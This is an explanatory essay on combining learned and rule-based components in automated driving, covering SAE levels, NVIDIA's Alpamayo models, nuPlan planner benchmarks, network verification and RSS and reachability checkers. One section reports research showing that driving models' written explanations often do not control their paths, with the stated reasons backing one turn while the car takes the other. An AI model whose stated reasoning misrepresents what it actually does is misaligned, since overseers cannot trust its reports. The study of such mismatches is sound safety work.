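# Trustworthiness and intelligence in autonomous driving, and the hybrid architectures that seek both

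## Why the two goals pull apart

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a vehicle, with or without a person on standby. Engineers want it to be both trustworthy and intelligent. Trustworthiness is confidence, justified by evidence, that the system will behave as required, even when parts fail or conditions are bad. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) write that the system must also withstand design errors, misuse, attacks and unpredictable events. Intelligence, in the narrow sense relevant to driving, is the ability to interpret varied scenes and choose suitable actions in situations that no designer listed.

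Neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of programming rule by rule, are the best available technology for interpreting a car's sensor readings, but they are also the components whose safe behaviour is hardest to prove. A hybrid architecture divides the driving between such learned components and a trusted core, a smaller part made up of explicit rules and models, on which the designers intend to base their safety argument.

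An unidentified object on the road shows the difference. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h at dusk and something low and dark lies in its lane. It may be a flattened box, a heap of wet leaves, a dog or a person who has fallen, and the right response depends on which it is. *Savvy* (Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo, 2024), which proposes a vehicle architecture, gives an illustrative list of responses: brake if nothing more is known about the object, drive on if it is flat or small, drive on slowly if it is soft (rubber, a plant, snow), steer around it if it is solid and there is room, give way if it is an animal, and stop if it is a human being.

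A rule-based system handles the scene through conditions and actions that engineers wrote down, such as braking for any object in the lane. This rule does not require identifying the object, and an engineer can work out when it will work. A car moving at speed v, whose brakes take effect after a delay t and slow it at a rate a, needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. At 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), with a delay of half a second and firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, the distance is 7 + 14 = 21 metres. If the sensors report the object from farther away than that, and the road and brakes match the assumptions, the car stops in time. But the rule also stops the car for wet leaves every time, even with traffic behind it. To add an exception for leaves, engineers would have to write a rule that distinguishes them from dogs by pixel values and radar echoes, which is close to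 hopeless because leaves, dogs and light vary so much.

A learned system does much better with the leaves. After training on many labelled examples, it can usually classify heaps and dogs that appear in none of them. But its developers have no calculation like the one above, so they cannot state in advance which images it will misclassify. It also makes some errors that no person would make. Sifakis and Harel mention an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

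### The driving task and its levels

*Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) divides driving into perception, prediction, planning and actuation. Perception turns camera, radar and laser data into a description of the surroundings, such as what an object is and how far away it is. Prediction estimates how these objects will move, for example that a dog may get up but a box will not. Planning selects a path and a speed, and actuation converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The sequence repeats continually, and Sifakis and Harel suggest a cycle on the order of a tenth of a second for safe driving.

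Engineers can build these steps as separate modules, each with an output that a person can inspect, or they can merge them. A learned driver is any part of the system that has learned from training data to propose how the car should move. It is an end-to-end model if engineers train it as a whole, from sensor data to a planned path or to steering and braking. Many designs fall in between. Cheng and colleagues describe networks that compute a few quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead, and leave the rest to conventional control. They also describe ChauffeurNet, a network that is given the positions of surrounding objects and learns only prediction and planning. A modular design is not automatically trustworthy, since every module may be a neural network, but designers can state requirements or add checks where the modules connect.

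How much the system must guarantee on its own depends on whether a person is supervising it. The standard classification, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) from the engineering standards body SAE, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). A level applies to the feature engaged at a given moment, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. At Level 2 (partial automation), the feature steers and controls speed, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the industry association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, adds that this person must be ready to take control at any time, with or without warning. At Level 4 (high automation), the system does not require anyone to take over; a summary chart by SAE (2022) gives the local driverless taxi as an example. SAE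 reserves the name "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, so a Level 2 feature counts as driver support however capable it is. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) reports that Level 2 is the level in wide use and places the critical difficulties in the step to Levels 3 and 4.

A Level 4 system works only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its designers intended it for. Because it has no driver to rely on, it needs a minimal risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop, for when it cannot continue safely. A narrow domain makes trustworthiness easier to achieve. Sifakis and Harel point out that a bounded area contains far fewer possible interactions and that its operators can install extra sensors along the roads. But the designers give up intelligence in return, because the car no longer has to cope with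 most of the world.

### The argument for combining models and learning

Sifakis and Harel begin with model-based engineering, the method that produced today's trustworthy cars, aircraft and factory systems. Developers write down what a system must do, build explicit models of it and its surroundings, split the requirements into properties for individual components, and check the components and their assembly against those properties. The method works if developers know the requirements at the outset and can divide them cleanly, but road traffic meets neither condition. One hazard analysis they cite for automated vehicles lists 176 types of hazard in nine categories. Classical practice calls for a mechanism to detect, isolate and recover from each, and the work multiplies when hazards occur together.

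Trustworthiness is hard to establish even for machines far simpler than a self-driving car. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) gives the example of a robot that parks customers' cars. A customer may reasonably ask whether it would notice a child left on the back seat or a pet asleep under a parked vehicle, what it would do next, and how it would react to a person running after it and yelling. Developers can prepare for these questions, but they also have to convince the public that the robot will handle conditions nobody has yet described, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

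End-to-end learning replaces the enumeration with training data. But according to Sifakis and Harel, nobody can explain the resulting system, and no rigorous technique exists for validating it. They add that manufacturers can change critical software through over-the-air updates, contrary to standard engineering practice, so even a very careful assessment may apply to a version no longer on the road.

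Sifakis and Harel propose a hybrid that uses learning to interpret sensor data and explicit models where engineers can state the goal mathematically. Whether engineers can do so depends largely on the time scale. Keeping a distance from obstacles or following a given path is a short-term goal, and established control theory can usually achieve it. Completing a trip is a long-term goal with less stringent requirements. Overtaking and crossing junctions lie in between and are the hardest, because the car has to meet safety requirements while other people behave unpredictably. To verify hybrid systems, Sifakis and Harel propose "relative verification", in which engineers prove the non-AI components correct on the assumption that the AI components are correct too. This requires a definition of correctness for neural networks, which they expect to be probabilistic.

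This argument by elimination finds a gap in each pure approach, but it does not establish that a combination closes both. Sifakis and Harel concede that checking a system while it runs, the remedy they favour for hazards that nobody can list, poses considerable technical difficulties and needs further research. Harel and colleagues had already argued that many of the challenges would remain even if researchers solved every open problem of machine learning, or if developers used only models and conventional programming. Deciding what a car ought to do in a strange situation is hard whichever method carries out the decision.

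In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) calls for failure rates on the order of 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation in safety-critical tasks, a level he says is currently impossible to achieve with AI components. That is one failure in a hundred million hours, or about 11,400 years of uninterrupted driving. Sifakis and Harel give 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour as the level of confidence that engineers reach for aircraft. Sifakis sets his figure for autonomous systems in general and does not derive it for cars. He also does not say what counts as a failure, which could be anything from a missed detection to a fatal crash. Whichever definition is used, the rate is too low for test driving alone to confirm in a practical time.

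### Deterministic, explainable and verifiable

Determinism, explainability and verifiability are different properties, though debates about neural networks in cars often treat them as one. A system is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. It is explainable if a person can follow the reasons for an output. It is verifiable if there is a precise specification of what it must do and a method for showing that it meets the specification in every case the specification covers.

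A trained network with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produces the same output each time it is given the same image, unless its designers have deliberately added randomness. Determining whether that output is right requires a specification, and no formula over pixel values defines which images contain a dog. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual substitute, which is to treat the labelled data as the specification. The labels give the right answers only for images in the data set, so they don't define what a proof of the network's correctness on the open road would have to show.

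Engineers can still prove other properties of some networks. Sifakis and Harel point to promising work on networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. These methods may let an analyst show that small changes to a particular image of a dog leave the output the same. The result would hold even if nobody could explain the output, but it would not show that the output is correct, since the network could misclassify the dog in every altered image too. Verification is also possible without determinism. Some planners that Cheng and colleagues list search by random sampling and may return a different path each time, but a short program can check whether each path meets a geometric condition, such as staying at least a metre from all reported objects.

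Sifakis draws a similar distinction between technical systems, in which a mathematical condition on inputs and outputs defines the correct result, and systems whose inputs require interpretation. He counts autopilots as technical because their inputs and outputs are numbers. That description fits a planner that receives positions and speeds much better than a network that receives camera images, and many cars contain both. He also says that engineers can only test neural networks, not verify them, because the networks lack explainability. The missing specification seems the deeper obstacle, since it would remain even if the networks' workings were transparent.

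### How far a more capable driver is a safer one

There is a serious case that the conflict is overstated. On this view, making a car more intelligent also makes it safer, because a car that recognises more obstacles hits fewer of them. The accident record supports this. Shoker and colleagues tabulate seven investigated incidents, most involving driver-assistance features, and conclude that in every one the learned system failed to recognise an obstacle or produce a plan in time, though their own table lists an uncalibrated camera as the cause of one. In Florida in 2016, a Tesla with its Autopilot feature engaged drove beneath a lorry crossing the highway; according to Tesla, the camera did not detect the white trailer against a bright sky. Better perception might well have prevented that crash, whereas a proof about the brakes would not have. Shoker and colleagues also object to designs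 that hand over to a simple safe mode whenever the AI is late, because these lose the AI's contribution to safety as well as its performance. They quote an estimate from RAND, a research institute, that delaying full deployment until automated cars are extraordinarily safe could lead to hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths over many years.

Trustworthiness concerns both how often a car crashes and what anyone can know about that in advance. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots that uses driving as its engineering reference, therefore does not infer trustworthiness from driving performance alone. One reason is that success in one situation does not reliably predict success in another. A driving examiner assumes that a learner who copes with a crowded junction will cope with a quiet one. Sifakis reports that simulation experiments contradict this assumption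 for AI drivers, which can manage a difficult scenario but fail an easier one with fewer vehicles. A machine-learned driver can therefore improve on average without anyone knowing in which situations it will fail.

The two goals also conflict over computing time, because richer recognition takes longer and the car keeps moving meanwhile. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. Shoker and colleagues, citing the official investigation, report that the sensors detected her about 6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and did not determine that the car had to brake until 1.3 seconds before impact. At the 50 km/h of the earlier example, a car travels about 65 metres in the intervening 4.7 seconds, about three times the distance it needs to stop. The Uber car's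 emergency braking was disabled, so the case does not isolate the effect of slow recognition, but a rule to brake for any object in the lane would have had time to work.

A cautious system can also cause harm, because it may brake for a danger that does not exist when another vehicle is close behind. Measures that reduce such false alarms, however, tend to increase the number of missed dangers. In the simplest version of this choice, described by Cheng and colleagues, two detection channels run in parallel, and the system can report an object when either channel does or only when both do. Requiring both makes the car brake for fewer phantoms but miss more real objects. A Tesla that hit a street sweeper in China in 2016, killing its driver, required camera and radar to agree before it took any action. Tesla said that in the Florida crash, the radar had filtered out the trailer as an overhead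 road sign to prevent false braking.

### Three divisions of labour

Sifakis sees the field moving gradually from monolithic end-to-end designs towards modular ones, though he gives no vehicle counts to support this. Modular designs still leave open what the trusted core should do. It can act as a checker, which accepts, corrects or rejects what the learned driver proposes. When the checker overrules the learned driver, a much simpler program called a fallback controller drives the car, if necessary to a controlled stop. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes the principle as wrapping a learned planner with a low-level safety monitor, which reduces the risk that an unverified component directly controls the car's motion. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies an established pattern of this kind to neural networks,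 treats AI components as untrustworthy by definition and relies on the architecture to isolate their unsafe behaviour. The learned driver then needs no proof of its own, but the checker has to detect a violation early enough for the fallback controller to respond.

Savvy, which Shoker and colleagues published as a concept without experimental results, is meant to address the problem of computing time. A rule-based supervisor limits how long the learned modules may compute, so that the car reacts in time to something it recognizes only as "an obstacle" instead of identifying it as an elephant too late.

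The remaining option is to use learning only for perception, not for driving decisions. *Pacti* (2023), which presents a tool for reasoning about components and their obligations, gives the example of a car approaching a crosswalk that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car has a separate controller for each class that perception can report. The controllers are easy to specify, and the difficulty lies in choosing among them. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2024) applies the idea to whole traffic systems, with a provably safe planner. The proof rests on assume-guarantee contracts, under which a component satisfies one property as long as its environment satisfies another. Perception has to make the planner's assumptions true, so the guarantee does not cover a dog that perception fails to report.

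## What a learned driver does and why it resists proof

How much the trusted core has to guard against depends on how good the learned driver's proposals are and on what engineers can establish about them before the car drives.

Many recent designs are vision-language-action models. Their developers start from a network that already relates images to text and train it to output motion as well. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one in detail. Its developer, the chipmaker NVIDIA, renamed the model Alpamayo 1 in January 2026.

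### From camera images to a path

In the paper's experiments, the model receives images from two forward cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, and a record of the car's recent motion. An encoder cuts each image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, turns each square into a list of numbers and merges the lists from neighbouring squares. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 lists, or tokens. Words and the car's motion also become tokens, so one network can process them with the images. These tokens, the model's internal representation of the scene, contain no explicit table of objects and positions, so an engineer can't look up whether the model has classified the dark shape in the lane as a dog.

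The main network, Cosmos-Reason, then writes a short explanation, one token at a time. NVIDIA calls this explanation a "Chain of Causation". It states a driving decision and its causes, for example that the car is moving right because construction barriers block part of the lane.

A smaller network, the action expert, generates the path. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in five or ten steps until they form 64 pairs, one for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the car turns. A simple model of vehicle motion converts the pairs into positions and headings, which rules out paths with sideways jumps. Different random numbers can lead to different paths, so repeating the process gives several candidates, such as passing an obstacle or waiting behind it. In the simulation tests, a conventional controller steers the car along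 the path.

One cycle takes 99 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres. Writing a 40-token explanation takes 70 of those milliseconds, and without it the cycle takes 29. *Alpamayo-R1* also reports that a test vehicle drove through city traffic without human intervention, but does not give the distance or number of trips.

The published models are larger than most cars could run. According to NVIDIA, Alpamayo 1 combines a main network of 8.2 billion parameters (weights) with an action expert of 2.3 billion, and needs at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights the company released in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters. NVIDIA's fact sheet, *LLM Info*, describes all of them as "teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". NVIDIA intends developers to use them to train smaller models that fit in a car.

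### Training by imitation and by reinforcement

NVIDIA's data for the 2025 paper consist of 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. In imitation learning, the model receives about two seconds of a recording and produces a path for the next six seconds. Training then adjusts the model's weights to bring that path closer to the one the human driver took.

The action expert trains on mixtures of a human driver's recorded sequence of accelerations and curvatures, *a*, and a sequence of random numbers, *ε*. Each mixture is *a*ₜ = *t*·*a* + (1 − *t*)·*ε*, where *t* lies between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the human's path). Given the mixture and the scene, the expert learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the human's path. When the car is driving, there is no recorded path, so the expert starts from noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction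 it predicts. Five steps of 0.2 bring *t* from 0 to 1.

The explanations come from a separate set of 700,000 labelled video segments. Each label contains at most one decision about speed and one about lateral movement, both from a fixed list, and may cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision. Without that restriction, a labeller who had watched the whole clip could cite an event that happened after the decision, and the model would learn to invent causes. Under the paper's plan, humans verify the labels for roughly a tenth of the data, and large models such as GPT-5 label the rest.

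Imitation teaches the model to copy good driving but gives it no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's own outputs. The model generates several for each scene, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. NVIDIA rewards explanations that another model rates highly, explanations that match the path, and paths that are smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's.

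These rewards apply to individual plans for recorded scenes. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* introduces a further step, AlpaGym, in which the model drives continuously in a simulator called AlpaSim. Each steering or braking decision changes what the model encounters next, so small errors can accumulate as they would on the road, and the model can learn from the result. So far, AlpaGym supports only the intermediate version, Alpamayo 1.5.

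The 2025 paper tests the benefit of explanations in 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. It compares Alpamayo with a model that learned from the same clips without explanations. Alpamayo left the road in 11 per cent of scenarios and the comparison model in 17 per cent, a clear gain. Alpamayo came too close to other road users in 3 per cent of scenarios and the comparison model in 4 per cent, but that difference is less than one of the 75 scenarios and well within the error ranges. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres with explanations. The two models are level, at 0.87 and 0.86 kilometres, when the count excludes close encounters that were not the car's fault.

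Later versions do better, though size alone may not be the reason. On a newer set of reconstructed scenes, NVIDIA, which developed the models, reports scores of 0.73 for Alpamayo 1, 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 1.50 ± 0.13 for Alpamayo 2 Super. The last two ranges overlap even though Alpamayo 2 Super has more than three times as many parameters as Alpamayo 1.5.

### Learned planners against rules

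NVIDIA compares its model with other learned models, so the results do not show how much learning adds over a good set of rules. The most extensive evidence on that question comes from nuPlan, a benchmark built on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It gives every planner the true positions of all objects and an accurate map, so it tests only planning.

In open-loop testing, the simulator replays the recording and measures how far the planner's proposed path is from the one the human drove. The proposal doesn't affect what happens next. In closed-loop testing, the planner controls the simulated car, so its earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later. The other vehicles may be non-reactive, repeating their recorded movements whatever the simulated car does, or reactive, adjusting to the car in front of them.

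Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that the two methods can rank planners in opposite orders. Their rule-based baseline was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old for following another car:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the desired gap. Engineers choose the constants a and δ. On an empty road, the car accelerates until v reaches v₀. As s shrinks towards s\*, the last term cancels the acceleration and then makes the car brake. In reactive closed-loop tests on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios, this formula scored 77 out of 100, and the best learned planner scored 72.

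Dauner and colleagues then built a stronger rule-based planner, PDM-Closed. It generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It assumes everyone else will keep a constant velocity, simulates each candidate for four seconds, and scores the results for progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. If even the best candidate would lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes hard. It scored 92 with reactive traffic but only 42 in open-loop testing. A small network called PDM-Open scored 86 in open-loop testing, although it received no information about other vehicles, but only 54 with reactive traffic. It could predict roughly where a human would drive, but in one closed-loop example its errors accumulated until the car left the road.

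These results exaggerated the strength of rules in some respects. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, notes that the reactive vehicles follow a formula similar to the Intelligent Driver Model, which may favour planners with the same assumptions. That cannot be the whole explanation, since PDM-Closed also led by 93 to 73 with non-reactive traffic, but its scoring function also closely resembles the benchmark's own. A replay of the human drivers' recorded paths scored only 80 with reactive traffic, but a replayed path cannot respond when the simulated traffic departs from the recording. A score of 92 is therefore little evidence of driving better than people.

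The ranking has since become less one-sided. *MDG* (2025), which introduces another learned model, lists the learned Diffusion Planner at 89.87 on Val14 with non-reactive traffic, close to PDM-Closed's 92.84. With reactive traffic the gap is still wide, with Diffusion Planner at 82.80 and PDM-Closed at 92.12. *CoPlanner* (2025) reports the best Val14 results of any learned planner in its comparison, in both traffic modes, but only after adding a refinement module, and its planner ranks candidates with a score modelled on PDM-Closed's. *Mosaic* (2026) names FlowDrive, a learned planner, as the leading open-source model and combines it with the rule-based PDM-Closed.

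Harder tests show how narrow PDM-Closed is. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that its score falls from 92.28 on Val14 to 41.88 on interPlan, a benchmark that also tests lane changes, which PDM-Closed cannot make. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the simple reactive traffic with a more realistic simulation and finds that rule-based planners lose their advantage.

Better rules close part of the gap, however. *RAD-LAD* (2026) presents a rule-based planner, RAD, that can change lanes and replan when it leaves its route. RAD scores 80.53 on Test14-Hard, 5.34 points above PDM-Closed and close to the best earlier hybrids. Test14-Hard contains scenarios selected because PDM-Closed had failed in them, and many of these required a lane change more than sophisticated judgement.

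| Planner | Type | Test set | Score with reactive traffic | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | rules | Val14 | 77 | Dauner and colleagues |
| PlanCNN | learned | Val14 | 72 | Dauner and colleagues |
| PDM-Closed | rules | Val14 | 92.12 | *MDG* |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | Val14 | 82.80 | *MDG* |
| PDM-Closed | rules | interPlan | 41.88 | *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* |
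| PDM-Closed | rules | Test14-Hard | 75.19 | *RAD-LAD* |
| RAD | rules | Test14-Hard | 80.53 | *RAD-LAD* |

Learning to predict other drivers better would add little to PDM-Closed's score on Val14. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* tested the planner in non-reactive traffic. It scored 92.84 when it assumed other vehicles would keep a constant velocity, 93.80 when it knew their movements perfectly, and 41.07 when it had no predictions at all. These scenarios last 15 seconds and mostly do not depend on subtle intentions. The experiment covers one planner, and prediction might help more in stranger traffic.

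None of these scores measures what learning adds to perception. A rule-based planner that scores 92 would still need a neural network to find the dog in the camera image.

### Why a proof is out of reach

Recorded human driving specifies a planner's task no better than labelled images specify a perception network's. In an example from Dauner and colleagues, the Intelligent Driver Model chose a different lane from the human driver and stayed safely on the road. The open-loop score penalised it because the measure treats the human's path as the only right answer. Alpamayo's developers allow for alternatives by generating six paths and counting only the one closest to the human's. This measure is useful for comparing models, but a model can do well on it even if the other five paths lead into a wall.

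Engineers could specify parts of the task instead, such as never hitting a pedestrian. They would then have to show that the condition holds for every input. An image of 448 by 280 pixels with three colour channels contains 376,320 values, and if each can take 256 levels, there are about 10 to the power of 906,000 possible images. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera will record, but nobody has a formula that separates the noise from possible street scenes. Testing in simulation or on the road can sample only a tiny fraction of those scenes.

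Sampling would be enough if the car met the same kinds of scene on the road as in training, but a learned driver's own mistakes can lead it into unfamiliar ones. Recordings of competent drivers include few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb, so a network trained on them may follow a small error with a larger one. *Towards learning-based planning* reports that neither altered training data nor closed-loop training removed this problem in its experiments. Larger data sets and simulators such as AlpaGym should reduce it, but they cannot show that no unfamiliar situation remains.

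Retraining, like an over-the-air update, can make existing evidence out of date. *Alpamayo-R1* shows that changing one reward can alter several behaviours. Rewarding only the quality of explanations reduced close encounters from 6.9 to 5.8 per cent but increased the average path error from 2.12 to 2.19 metres. Adding a reward for matching the explanation to the path cut the error to 1.92 metres but raised close encounters to 6.2 per cent. Adding a safety reward then reduced close encounters to 3.7 per cent. The developers measured these side effects but had no way to calculate them in advance.

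### What formal verification can do

Formal verification can prove limited properties of a network. Suppose, for example, that a network receives the brightness of two pixels, x and y, each between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit computes A = max(0, x − y), another computes B = max(0, y − x), and the output is 1 − A − B. An analyst wants to prove that the output always exceeds 0.7.

The quick method passes ranges through the network. Since x − y lies between −0.2 and 0.2, both A and B lie between 0 and 0.2, so the output is at least 0.6. The property is true, but this bound is too loose to prove it because it allows A and B to both be 0.2 at once. Splitting the problem into two cases proves the property. If x is at least y, then B is zero and the output is at least 0.8. If x is less than y, then A is zero and the same bound holds.

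Each unit that may be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 50 such units can produce up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a million billion. Verification tools avoid most of this work by calculating the range of values units can take and splitting into separate cases selectively. The size of network they can handle depends on its structure and how much the inputs may vary, as well as on the number of weights. Most units stay fixed on or off under very small changes to one image, but almost any unit could be in either state across the full variety of street scenes.

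Tools for verifying neural networks are mature enough for an annual competition. In the 2025 contest, eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, on hardware of equal cost (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers define a standard file format for the network and another for the property to prove.

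That second file, which must define the permitted inputs and required outputs mathematically, is the main obstacle for a learned driver. An engineer could write one for a small network that receives a distance and two speeds, or for slight changes to a single photograph. For Alpamayo, the engineer would need a mathematical definition of all relevant traffic scenes. The engineer would then need bounds that remain useful through more than 10 billion weights and hold for every random starting point of the action expert.

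### Whether the written reasons explain the path

Developers of reasoning models offer explanations as another way to build trust. NVIDIA describes Alpamayo's decisions as "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". A readable account of why the car braked could help an investigator find faults if the stated reasons match the car's behavior and actually influence it.

*Alpamayo-R1* measures how well the model's explanation matches its path. A program converts the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the explanation, and checks whether the two agree on both speed and direction. After imitation learning, a half-billion-parameter version had an agreement score of 0.62. In one mismatch, the explanation correctly said that the car should stop at a stop sign and then continue, but the path ended halfway and the car never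 moved off again.

When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the explanations, another model's rating of them rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but their agreement with the car's path fell to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised that figure to 0.85, and the final version, which added the safety reward, scored 0.83. The program that checks agreement counts explanations it cannot interpret as mismatches, so some of the remaining mismatches may be measurement errors.

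Even perfect agreement would not prove that the reasons cause the path. A model could learn to produce both from the same cues, or write a plausible description of a path it would have chosen anyway. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested this by training driving models with and without explanations, camera images and information about the car's own motion. In closed-loop nuPlan tests with non-reactive traffic, the full model scored 92.38. A version that wrote no explanations scored 92.60, and one that also received no images scored 92.54. Removing the car's speed, past positions and navigation goal reduced the score to 79.19.

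After the full model had written its explanation, they also replaced its stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model generate the path. The score hardly changed, at 92.17. In another test, they mirrored the car's recent sideways movement without changing the images. In every output they inspected from a version with additional reinforcement learning, the explanation still supported the correct turn, but the path went the other way.

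This is strong evidence that the explanations had little influence on those models, but it leaves open whether the same is true of Alpamayo. Song and colleagues worked mainly with 7-billion-parameter models that wrote their paths as text, and they graded paths over only three seconds. A version without images matched the full model, so the scenarios probably depended little on seeing, and the test may contain too few situations in which reasoning matters. Alpamayo has a separate action expert that receives the network's internal record of the explanation. On difficult recorded scenes, its version with explanations came 12 per cent closer to the human's path than the one without. But that gain could come from training on explanations rather than from the words the network writes while driving. Replacing Alpamayo's explanation during a drive, as Song and colleagues did with their models, would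 distinguish between these two causes.

A sensible explanation gives little assurance about the manoeuvre that follows it until someone shows that the explanation controls the path. A safety check therefore has to examine the path itself.

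## How a proposed manoeuvre is checked

A learned driving system outputs a path as a series of positions and speeds for the next few seconds, and a checker can test that path without information about how the network produced it. The checker needs a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, and assumptions about how they may move. Three checking methods are supported by mathematical proofs. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, compares the gaps between vehicles with minimum safe distances given by a formula. Reachability analysis calculates every place other road users could occupy. A control barrier function corrects a steering or braking command instead of accepting or rejecting it.

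### A following distance with a proof

No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. A car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot escape if another car swerves into it, and it could avoid such positions only by staying parked. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore set a different goal: the car should never cause a crash. They developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, as a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. RSS formalises five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash you can without causing another.

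The rule about hitting someone from behind leads to a minimum following distance. Suppose the front car, travelling at v_f, suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the model allows for. The rear car, travelling at v_r, needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and at worst it is still accelerating at a rate a. In that time it covers v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, which takes at most another (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min). The front car covers v_f²/(2·b_max) before it stops. The gap has to make up the difference:

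d = max(0, v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

Comparing the stopping points is enough because the model assumes that the rear car brakes more gently than the front car. After their speeds become equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second, a = 2 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². If the rear car can reliably brake at 4 m/s², the distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If it can reliably brake at 6 m/s², the third term falls to 36.75 and the distance to 22 metres.

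The parameters determine how many cars fit on the road. With cars 5 metres long, a lane could carry about 1,590 cars an hour at the longer gap and 2,670 at the shorter one. A cautious engineer might also refuse to assume any limit on the front car's braking. The last term then disappears, and the rear car must treat the front car as already stationary. The longer gap grows to 65 metres, and the lane carries only about 1,020 cars an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this extreme would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads.

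A checker uses the formula to calculate d for every vehicle ahead. As long as each gap is larger than its d, the learned driver may accelerate or brake as it proposes. When a gap becomes too small, the car must not accelerate faster than a during the response time. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If several vehicles are nearby, the checker calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest.

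The proof covers each unsafe gap in turn. No rear-end collision can happen while the gap is safe, and when it becomes unsafe, the prescribed response either restores a safe gap or stops the car in time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the rule for movement along a lane in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about continuous motion combined with discrete decisions. It confirms that no collisions occur under the model's assumptions and extends the proof to executable code, which rules out errors in implementing the formula.

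If two cars approach each other in one lane, both have to stop, so the gap between them must be at least the sum of their stopping distances. At 20 m/s each, with the same response values and braking at 6 m/s², that is 94 metres.

The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max, and the rear car cannot determine in advance how hard the front car can brake. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² in the 22-metre example, it stops in 5 metres less than the formula assumes, and the rear car can hit it at about 28 km/h.

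### Everywhere another road user could be

Reachability analysis uses one procedure for every kind of encounter, such as following, merging or crossing, whereas RSS needs a separate rule for each. The checker starts from each road user's measured position and speed, with a margin for measurement error, and calculates all the places the road user could occupy at each later moment.

If a car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s², it will be between 6 and 11.5 metres further on after one second. After three seconds it may have stopped at 6.25 metres or reached 43.5 metres. The range of possible positions has grown from 5.5 to about 37 metres, and it also widens sideways if the car can change lanes. The checker can narrow this range by assuming that the driver obeys traffic law. With a 50 km/h limit, the farthest possible position after three seconds falls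 from 43.5 to about 39 metres.

The checker accepts a path only if the car can follow the first part of it and then switch to a safe fallback path. The fallback must avoid every place that other road users could occupy, and it must end where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as at a standstill in its own lane. If the checker finds such a fallback, the car stores it and follows the first part of the proposed path. If not, the car follows the fallback stored in the previous cycle, which is still valid because the earlier calculation covered everything other road users could do. The car therefore always has a verified fallback, provided that it had one at the start.

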